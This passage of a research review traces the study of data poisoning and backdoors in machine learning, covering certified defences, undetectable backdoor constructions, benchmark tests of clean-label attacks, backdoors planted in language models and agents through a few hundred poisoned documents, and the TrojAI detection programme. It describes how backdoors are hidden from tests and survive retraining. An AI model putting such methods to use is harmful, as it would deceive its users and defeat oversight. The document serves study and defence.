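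*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtained stronger guarantees from voting by using each part of the data in several networks. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes $n$ clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than roughly $N/n$ poisoned examples in a training set of $N$. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, as long as the networks learn from as few examples as possible.

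*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to give exact guarantees for ordinary training, without voting or added noise. Exact calculations can be very slow, and Mohgaonkar and colleagues report that an earlier exact method was practical only for a few hundred training examples. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) covers both poisoning and differential privacy in one framework, and *RPP* (2026) offers a guarantee for detecting poisoned examples.

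### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Defences that certify training assume that the defender does the training. Someone who buys a finished model can only test it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that no efficient test can detect some backdoors, where an efficient test is one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Their exact result depends on what the tester can see.

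If a tester can only submit inputs and look at the outputs, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor in any classifier. The trigger is a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, so the tester has practically no chance of finding an input that activates the backdoor. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction doesn't hide the part of the model that checks signatures, so someone who looked inside the model might notice it.

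If the tester can see every weight and all the training data, the proof covers a much narrower class of models. These are networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer weights are random and whose output weights are the only ones set by training. The attacker trains on the customer's data as instructed but hides a secret pattern in the supposedly random weights. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. For another, it would require solving sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few coordinates of noisy data.

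The white-box proof therefore doesn't apply to a typical deep network, in which gradient descent changes every layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that a known random distribution of weights provides a clear standard for what a clean network looks like, but nobody knows such a distribution for pretrained models. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) adds that the lattice-based backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key could efficiently find even stronger adversarial examples.

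Bogdanov and colleagues proved that, in deep networks that start with a fixed random layer, even a tester with unlimited computing power can detect their backdoor only slightly better than by guessing. This backdoor lets its owner find pairs of different inputs to which the network gives nearly the same output, rather than force a chosen label as the other backdoors in this history do.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the 2022 approach to modern image networks. In one test on CIFAR-10, a backdoored network classified 90% of deer images as horses when the trigger was added, but a clean network did the same for 64%. The backdoor also lowered overall accuracy from 94% to 89%, which a careful customer might notice.

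An attacker who can only poison labels can't achieve this kind of secrecy in full. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that if training can teach a model to recognise triggers from a certain number of labelled examples, a defender with the same number can learn the same recognition rule by repeating the training. However, the defender needs inputs known to contain the trigger, and the proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It also doesn't cover poisons whose images the attacker has optimised.

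### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't tell whether a model has a backdoor could retrain it as a precaution. Goldwasser and colleagues showed in 2022 that an attacker can make a backdoor survive retraining, which settled a question that *Fine-Pruning* had left open. The attacker can rewrite any network as a somewhat larger one that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent doesn't change. The buyer would probably notice, though, that retraining had no effect.

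Researchers analysed a defence that averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of each input. It works if the noise is much larger than the change the trigger makes. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can choose a larger trigger.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues took a different approach, which they compared to washing one's hands without checking for germs. Their approach builds on an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, so that only the last two digits count, but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute 7 + 5, the user picks a random number, such as 40, and asks for 7 + 40 and 5 − 40. The answers are 47 and 65, which the program then adds to get 12. All three steps are right at least 55% of the time, so the user can repeat the process with new random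 numbers and take the most common answer.

Applied to a model, this means that the defender submits other inputs instead of the attacker's input. These look like ordinary random data, on which an accurate model is usually right, and the defender works out the answer for the original input from the results. Noisy copies of the original don't offer the same protection, because they stay close to it and an attacker can corrupt the model's outputs for all nearby inputs.

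The method requires a known mathematical relationship between the correct labels for different inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved that it works when the correct labels nearly follow a linear or polynomial function, or one of a class of yes-or-no rules that includes shallow decision trees. No such relationship is known for recognising faces or road signs, so the proofs don't cover the image classifiers that most of the early attacks targeted.

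## How well the attacks held up in common tests

Most of the success rates given so far come from the inventors of each attack, who also chose the network, the images and the training settings. Shafahi and colleagues mostly used frogs as poisons and airplanes as targets, Zhu and colleagues used only ships and frogs, and neither group picked the classes at random for each trial. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, first released in 2020, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested six attacks under the same conditions.

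### Changing one condition at a time

The researchers first repeated four of the attacks on CIFAR-10 in roughly their original settings, then changed one condition at a time. Each figure in the table comes from 100 trials. For each trial, they randomly chose a target image, the images to alter and one of ten trained networks.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Label-consistent backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
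|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original settings | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Ordinary training and augmentation | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| 18-layer victim network | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
| Pixels changed by at most 8 levels | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Victim pretrained on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |
| Target image flipped | 7% | 40% | not tested | not tested |

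"Ordinary training" here means random crops and flips, rescaled pixel values and the standard form of gradient descent. The first two attacks had originally faced networks trained with Adam, a variant that adapts the step size for each weight. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that networks trained the standard way are much harder to poison. For feature collision, though, the success rate was already down to 42% when they kept Adam and added only the rescaling and augmentation, so the training method probably wasn't the cause. (For the convex polytope attack, the main text gives 19.09% instead of the 12% in the appendix.)

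The 1% result for the label-consistent backdoor is less damaging to the attack than it looks, because it applies to the version with a trigger in one corner. Turner and colleagues had already replaced that version because of this weakness.

Feature collision suffered most from the limit on visible changes. The original method penalised large changes but did not cap them, and one of its poisons, which began as a picture of a cat, ended up unrecognisable, so it no longer looked correctly labelled as a "clean-label" poison should. The original transfer-learning test was also unusual, because the victim was trained on CIFAR-10 and then retrained on the same images with the poisons added. In effect, the attacker tampered with the last few passes through data the network had already been trained on. The convex polytope attack did better when the initial training and the retraining used different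 datasets.

Feature collision failed in 93 of 100 trials when the target image was flipped left to right. An attacker outside the laboratory would face more variation than this, because someone who wants a camera to misidentify their car can't know exactly which photograph the camera will take.

### Six attacks on one benchmark

In their benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues limited every attack to changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels and gave all the attacks the same randomly chosen targets. In the transfer test on CIFAR-10, the victim took a network pretrained on another dataset and trained its last layer on 2,500 images, 25 of them poisoned. In the other CIFAR-10 test, the victim trained a network from scratch on 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned. The researchers ran similar tests on Tiny-ImageNet with 250 poisons. "Known" means the attacker had the victim's pretrained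 network.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 transfer, known | CIFAR-10 transfer, unknown | CIFAR-10 from scratch | Tiny-ImageNet transfer, known | Tiny-ImageNet transfer, unknown | Tiny-ImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
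| *Witches' Brew* | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 3% | 1% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% | 3% | 0.5% | 0% |

Some of these scores may be no higher than they would be without an attack. Clean networks in the CIFAR-10 transfer test misclassified 20% to 25% of images, so on average they would give any particular wrong label to 2% or 3% of images.

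*Witches' Brew* was the only attack that often worked against CIFAR-10 networks trained from scratch. Its 26% success rate is an average of 45% against the 18-layer design used to make the poisons, 25% against a second design and 8% against a third. On Tiny-ImageNet, the victim's network had the same design as the attacker's, which may explain why Bullseye Polytope did so much better there. The Tiny-ImageNet results also come from only 25 trials, so the gap between 44% and 32% is three images.

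More poison helped some attacks. When the attacker poisoned all 250 images of one class, out of 2,500 transfer images, feature collision succeeded 93% of the time against a known network. Against unknown networks, it succeeded 69% of the time when the attacker made the poisons with several networks at once. But Schwarzschild and colleagues doubted that a real attacker could get so many images into a dataset. They searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and found that no website supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results.

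All six attacks in the benchmark use correct labels and small changes. The benchmark included no BadNets-style attack, although an attacker who can choose labels has a much easier job. Turner and colleagues found that 75 mislabelled images with a trigger were enough to create a very effective backdoor in a network trained from scratch. The low scores are therefore evidence about clean-label poisoning of image classifiers, but not much evidence about attacks by dishonest trainers or insiders who label data.

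### Everyday objects as triggers

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested mislabelled poisons with triggers that people can buy and wear. Earlier evidence on physical triggers was limited mainly to one stop sign with a Post-it note and five friends in glasses. Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 pictures of ten volunteers, with and without seven trigger objects, in many indoor and outdoor settings.

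The attacker could add photographs labeled with the wrong name to the training set but had no control over training. The victim retrained the last two layers of a pretrained face-recognition network. The next table gives the attack success rate when a quarter of the training images were poisoned, averaged over runs targeting each volunteer in turn. The last column shows the lowest accuracy on clean images among the three networks, which scored 99% or 100% without a backdoor.

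| Object | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 | Lowest clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 96% | 98% | 90% |
| Sunglasses | 100% | 94% | 100% | 99% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 95% | 99% | 90% |
| White tape | 98% | 81% | 95% | 94% |
| Bandana | 98% | 98% | 99% | 94% |
| Earrings | 69% | 85% | 58% | 63% |

The dots and tattoos lowered clean accuracy by about ten points in some networks, so Wenger and colleagues' description of the effect as negligible is true of the sunglasses but not of those two triggers.

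Earrings failed as triggers because people wear them at the edge of the face. Their size was not the cause, since the tattoos were about the same size and worked well. Heatmaps showed that the networks relied on the middle of the face and made little use of its edges. When the researchers digitally moved the earrings onto the face, the earrings' success rate rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the sunglasses off the face lowered the sunglasses' success rate from 99% to 81%.

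An attacker who uses real objects as triggers doesn't have to photograph anyone wearing them, because networks trained on pictures with sunglasses or a bandana pasted in also responded to people wearing the real thing. Blurring, compressing or adding noise to the test photographs did little to stop the larger triggers, even when it lowered accuracy on photographs without a trigger. In another test, the attacker contributed pictures of only 10 of 75 people, poisoned a quarter of those pictures, and chose the target from the other 65 people. Sunglasses, bandana and tattoos still worked at least 97% of the time, dots 85% and white tape 68%.

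The amount of poison in the main experiment was less realistic. The training set had about 430 clean photographs, or 43 per person, so a 25% share of poison meant adding roughly 140 photographs, all labelled as the target. More than three quarters of the photographs with that label therefore showed somebody wearing the object, usually the wrong person, which anyone looking through them would have noticed.

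This may also help explain why four defences did badly. *Neural Cleanse* flagged 60% of the networks with the dot trigger, 30% of those with tape, 10% of those with sunglasses and none of those with other triggers. Spectral signatures found 41–45% of the poisoned images, and removing them lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points. Activation clustering found about half but wrongly flagged 58–74% of the clean images. STRIP caught 11–41% of triggered inputs. Wenger and colleagues concluded that clean faces and faces with real objects activate many of the same neurons, and their measurements support this. But spectral signatures and activation clustering also look for a minority within each class, and here the clean images were the minority.

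### A percentage or a number?

Most early papers stated the amount of data an attacker could poison as a percentage, even though training sets differed greatly in size. A quarter of the data was about 140 pictures in Wenger and colleagues' study, while 10% was at least 6,000 in Gu and colleagues'. To test whether percentages are a fair way to compare attacks, Schwarzschild and colleagues varied the size of the training set while always poisoning 1% of it.

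| Attack | 5 poisons in 500 images | 50 in 5,000 | 500 in 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Label-consistent backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |

The convex polytope attack looks far better than the label-consistent backdoor on the smallest training set and far worse on the largest. Readers can therefore compare papers that report success "with 1% of the data poisoned" only if the papers used training sets of similar size.

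The question matters much more for language models, which learn from billions of words. Larger models usually train on more text, so they would be harder to attack if an attacker had to poison a fixed percentage of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained models of every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text and trained each combination three times.

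Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then a string of random tokens, to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. Souly and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. An increase of more than 50 after the trigger meant the output was noticeably garbled. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 for every model size.

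For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 poisoned documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model trained on the usual amount of text. The larger model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text, but it learned the backdoor after about the same number of poisoned documents.

They found a similar pattern in two other settings. In the first, they resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples determined success when they made up anywhere from 0.1% to 5% of the training data, although the model needed more of them when they were concentrated in fewer batches. In the second, they fine-tuned chat models to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference.

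The backdoor in the main experiment makes a model write nonsense after a strange phrase, which is a nuisance but of little use to an attacker. Anthropic, which took part in the study, described such backdoors as "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues also didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

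### Tests of the constant-number result in 2026

*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs that planted hidden tool calls in a model with 4 billion weights. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but the model needed more of them. No run with fewer than 750 succeeded, even when they made up 49% of the data, and runs often succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, so these runs are weaker evidence about dilution than the pretraining experiments.

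*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) suggests a possible mechanism, based on a single-neuron model that can be solved exactly. If $\pi$ is the poisoned share of the training data, the trigger strength the attacker needs grows as $\pi^{-1/2}$ when the model's features are fixed, but only as $\pi^{-1/4}$ when the model learns its own features. Making the share 10,000 times smaller would therefore require a trigger 100 times stronger in the first case and 10 times stronger in the second.

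The clearest limit on the figure of 250 documents comes from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tried to make an agent, a model that carries out commands on a user's computer, run a malicious command when it met the trigger. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data to act as assistants and agents. With 250 poisoned documents, the attack failed in all five runs on models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. With 2,500, it worked on at most 1.4% of prompts, even though a prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 tries worked.

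Larger numbers of poisoned documents gave erratic results. In one run, 50,000 gave a 20.8% success rate in the 1.7-billion-weight model. Models of the same size, trained on more text with about ten times as many poisoned documents, averaged only 4.0% with the same trigger. Hu and colleagues trained most of the low-dose models only once, so the exact number needed is unclear. It is also unclear how much of the difference from the earlier result comes from the more complicated behaviour and how much from the extra training, which the 2025 experiments left out.

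Model size may itself affect how well an attack works. When Hu and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of a fixed amount of text, success with a more effective trigger rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and 92.7% in the larger ones. Graf and colleagues found something close to the opposite when they used planted comments to make models favour one name over another. Before instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, the effect was about the same at every size. Afterwards, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. That experiment measured a general preference rather than a response to a trigger, so both results may be right.

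The percentage of poisoned data does matter for attacks that try to make a model worse overall. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the damage to a language model's predictions on clean text follows an approximate power law in the poisoned share. This makes sense because training on ordinary text keeps correcting a general loss of quality but does little to correct a backdoor, since ordinary text rarely contains the trigger.

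Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a small digit classifier on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4, all with a white patch and labelled 7, along with some correctly labelled images of other digits. The patch then made the network label 9.8% of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7. Adding 9,000 ordinary, correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%. Adding the same number of 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s instead lowered it to 6.2%.

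Without the clean images of 0 to 4, the network could fit the wrong labels from the shapes of the digits alone. The clean images paired the same shapes with the correct labels, so the network had to learn the patch to tell the two sets apart. Turner and colleagues had faced a similar problem with correctly labelled birds, and solved it by making the birds harder to recognise.

Clarke and colleagues saw the same effect in a language model with 8 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that had instructions to answer in German. Each prompt included the name "Michael" as the trigger. This data had no effect on its own, but when they added 100,000 similar lists without the name or the German instruction, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael. The backdoor still needed at least about 500 poisoned lists,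 and when these were already a very small share of the data, adding more clean data weakened it again. Adding general instructions instead of number lists produced no German. A defender who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore find nothing, then create the backdoor by mixing the batch with clean data.

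## How research effort moved towards defence

Researchers worked on defences as well as attacks from the start, and the number of papers on defence grew after 2017. Nelson and colleagues tested a defence in the same 2008 paper in which they attacked the SpamBayes filter. In 2017, the Maryland group tested three defences in *Neural Trojans*, Chen and colleagues tried several that failed, and Steinhardt, Koh and Liang proved limits on the damage poisoning could do. Even so, accounts of this field often say that attacks came first and that researchers turned to defence later. In July 2020, Gao and colleagues wrote in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that defence research was "far behind the attack side".

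### Counting the papers

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) provide the closest thing to a systematic count in *SoK*, a review of how researchers test backdoor defences. They collected papers on such defences from four security conferences and five AI conferences. The table shows the sum of their figures for each year.

| Year | Security conferences | AI conferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
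| 2019 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2020 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2021 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 2022 | 3 | 21 | 24 |
| 2023 | 14 | 37 | 51 |
| 2024 | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| 2025 (incomplete) | 11 | 25 | 36 |

The count includes only papers that appeared at the nine conferences and dates them by conference rather than preprint, so the early totals are too low. The only paper counted for 2018 is *Spectral Signatures*, although *Fine-Pruning*, activation clustering and SentiNet date from the same year. The count also omits defences tested in 2017, because it starts in 2018, the year to which Abad and colleagues date the first countermeasures. Even so, the rise from 3 papers in 2020 to 51 in 2023 is too large to result from the counting rule. Most of the growth in defence research came after researchers had invented the main kinds of attack.

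This doesn't show that defence took a larger share of the work, because Abad and colleagues did not count attacks. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) counted both. Starting from the references of 16 review papers, Zhang labelled 644 papers as attacks and 518, about 45%, as defences. The yearly numbers were close until about 2015. Attack papers then outnumbered defence papers, and the gap was widest in 2021. It narrowed after 2022, but Zhang attributes this mainly to the delay before review papers cite new work.

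These figures cover AI security as a whole, including adversarial examples and attacks on privacy, so the pattern for poisoning alone could differ. Surveys limited to poisoning disagree about whether attacks or defences are more numerous. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reviewed more than 80 papers and classed 54% as attacks, 35% as defences and 11% as both. Cinà and colleagues, who covered computer vision, listed about 45 attacks and more than 70 defences. These counts depend partly on which papers each group chose to include and how it counted papers that contain both, such as *Neural Trojans*, which has an attack and three defences.

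The evidence therefore supports a weaker version of the common account. Work on attacks and defences grew together from 2017, and conference papers on backdoor defences became common only from 2021. None of these counts shows the share of defence work rising between 2017 and 2020.

Zhang argues that academic publishing favours attacks. An attack succeeds if it breaks one model under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and against attackers who adapt to it. Security conferences in Zhang's sample published 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, but AI conferences were nearly balanced, with 332 and 297. Zhang also considers the opposing view that a young field needs more attack research, because nobody can defend against threats they don't understand. That argument fits 2017 better than 2021, when the gap between attack and defence papers was widest.

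### Why so many researchers worked on detection

In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues called for techniques to verify and inspect neural networks, like the tools programmers already had for software. Inspection and repair were also the main options in their outsourcing scenario. Later research followed this direction. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on a model after training, and 33% work during training. Fewer than 5% clean the data beforehand or combine stages.

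Research groups could also run the experiments without special equipment, using MNIST or CIFAR-10, which they could download. About 80% of the defence papers came with public code that other groups could reuse. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) added a public list of papers and other resources.

That survey was one of at least four on poisoning or backdoors in 2020, a sign that researchers had begun to see the subject as a field of its own. The surveys organised it in different ways. Gao and colleagues sorted attacks by the stage at which the attacker gets in, from the programmer's code to the deployed model. Li and colleagues separated defences that had worked in experiments from those with a proof. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, released in December, put backdoors and triggerless poisoning, often studied by separate groups, into one scheme.

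Experiments that needed few resources made it easy to start but narrowed what people studied. More than 73% of the defence papers used MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% used the much larger ImageNet. Cinà and colleagues found around fifty defences tested against patch triggers, but only eleven tested against semantic triggers, such as the green cars in the federated learning experiments. When Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments, defences that worked on small datasets often did much worse on harder ones. The number of papers is therefore a poor measure of how much protection the defences provide.

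### TrojAI and GARD

The US government also funded work on inspecting finished models. IARPA, the research agency of the country's intelligence services, announced the TrojAI programme in February 2019, and work began in 2020. According to its documentation, TrojAI did not rely on protecting the training data because modern datasets can have a billion examples, too many to check, and many users never see the data.

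*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programme worked. In each round, the testers trained a batch of models and planted backdoors in about half of them. They published some of the models so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. The US standards institute, NIST, ran it on the secret models without an internet connection, so nobody could adjust the detector or inspect a suspicious model by hand. The detector had to give the probability that each model contained a backdoor. Four research teams had contracts, and anyone else could enter through a public leaderboard.

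The score was at first the cross-entropy:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $p_i$ is the detector's probability for model $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if that model has a backdoor and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A detector that judges ten models, each with 99% confidence, and is wrong about one scores 0.47. Capping its confidence at 90% improves the score to 0.33, although the detector still makes the same mistake. Teams soon learned to do this and spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities. The programme later changed its main measure to the one used for MNTD, which depends on how a detector ranks the models rather than on its exact probabilities.

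The first round, in June 2020, had 1,200 image classifiers, and the teams received 1,000 of them. Later rounds covered film reviews and other text, object detection, simulated robots, malware detectors and finally large language models. The testers built 19,264 models across all the rounds. They gave the teams fewer example models over time, in some rounds only one clean and one backdoored, because a real customer would not have a thousand labelled examples.

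After it was extended in 2022, the programme added the task of removing backdoors. For this task, the testers measured how often the trigger still worked after the attempted removal and how much accuracy the model had lost on inputs without the trigger.

### What TrojAI concluded

Reese and colleagues found that detectors mostly used one of two approaches. Weight analysis checks a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It was fast and worked well on small models when similar models were available for comparison, but was much less effective on large ones. Trigger inversion, the approach of *Neural Cleanse*, took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew.

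The way the testers built the models also affected the results. Networks trained from random weights differed so much that a backdoor was hard to pick out in the weights. When the testers instead fine-tuned many copies of one public model, a team could compare each copy with the original and look for odd changes. Large language models were too expensive to train from scratch, so all the rounds on them used fine-tuned models, and the results may not apply to a model that an attacker poisoned during its original training.

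False alarms were a problem throughout, partly because clean networks can learn shortcuts that look like backdoors, such as treating grass as evidence of a cow. Detectors also tended to fit one round too closely. Many worked across different network designs but were very sensitive to details such as the size of the training steps. Adapting a method from images to text took substantial extra work.

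One experiment suggests that the official tests may have been too easy. The April 2024 round on language models included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Four teams' best detectors each separated the clean and backdoored test models perfectly, although there were only 12 test models. When the testers tried the same detectors on models whose backdoors worked less often, results varied widely, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. In an earlier round on answering questions, weaker backdoors had made little difference, lowering detection scores by a median of less than 0.05 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. A backdoor that works only sometimes can still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly.

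The testers also examined whether a program trained by rewards would learn on its own to behave well while observed and badly afterwards. It did not do so in their simple simulated environments, but they could easily use poisoned data to train a model to behave this way.

Reese and colleagues concluded that backdoors can be detected but that no method can guarantee removing them completely. They called large language models a "security crisis" because the number of possible text triggers makes the older search methods impractical. Microsoft's scanner, published the same year, avoids part of this problem.

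Over much of the same period, DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a broader programme called GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception). It funded defences against adversarial examples as well as poisoning, along with shared software for testing those defences.

### What companies feared

While research on attacks and defences grew, most companies had barely begun to think about either. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations, 18 of them with more than 1,000 employees, for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one, they spoke to the developer in charge of building machine learning models and the person responsible for security. In some smaller organisations, one person held both roles.

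Kumar and colleagues asked 28 organisations which attack from a list would affect them most. Poisoning came first with 10 choices, followed by model stealing with 6. Backdoors and attacks that recover private information from a model each had 4, and adversarial examples had only 2, despite the large amount of research on them. The answers for all the attacks add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one. Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning ranked so high partly because people remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had taught to make offensive statements. One financial company mentioned Tay when explaining its worry about giving customers bad recommendations.

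*Dataset Security for Machine Learning* later cited the interviews as evidence that organisations were "significantly more afraid" of poisoning than of other attacks. A lead of 10 to 6 among 28 organisations is weak support for that claim. The group was also unusual, since 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance and healthcare, and ten were cybersecurity firms. It included no startups, and most of the organisations were in the United States or Europe.

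Of the 25 organisations that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 of 28, which doesn't match its table.) Only five had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning, and six were ready to assign staff to the problem. One security analyst worried more about deceptive emails and ordinary malware, and said attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic". Many analysts assumed that popular programming libraries already protected their models, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to deal with the problem. Because these firms were more concerned with security than most, the average company was probably even less prepared.

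Later studies suggest that awareness remained low. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Boenisch and colleagues found that the 72 practitioners they studied put a working product ahead of security and knew little about the threats. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022) cites 15 interviews by Bieringer and colleagues, who found evidence that attacks on AI systems happened but were rudimentary.

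### Attacks outside the laboratory

The documented cases of poisoning are similarly crude. Besides Tay, Cinà and colleagues list chatbots in China and South Korea that picked up objectionable language from users, and an attack on a search engine's suggestions. In another case, extremists labelled pictures of portable ovens on wheels as "Jewish baby strollers" to corrupt Google's image search. Reese and colleagues add attempts to teach Gmail's spam filter to accept spam. These attackers used ordinary public access to systems that learn from their users, much like the theoretical attackers of 2006 and 2008. Opponents of AI who serve faulty text to web crawlers also aim only to make models worse.

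An intern at the Chinese company ByteDance allegedly changed code without permission and sabotaged the training of a model. The reported conduct is closer to that of the dishonest trainer in *BadNets*, but public details are limited, and the case appears to have involved disruption rather than a trigger.

In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that backdoors with hidden triggers, the kind researchers had developed from 2017, were "not currently being seen in the wild". The harmful models on public sites contained ordinary malware instead. In a demonstration called PoisonGPT, researchers had shown that they could offer a tampered language model under a name easily confused with a real one. TrojAI researchers applied their detectors to models from public collections and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

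This is only weak evidence that nobody has planted such a backdoor. TrojAI's results show that detectors often fail on unfamiliar kinds of models, and a victim who never sees the trigger has no reason to report anything.
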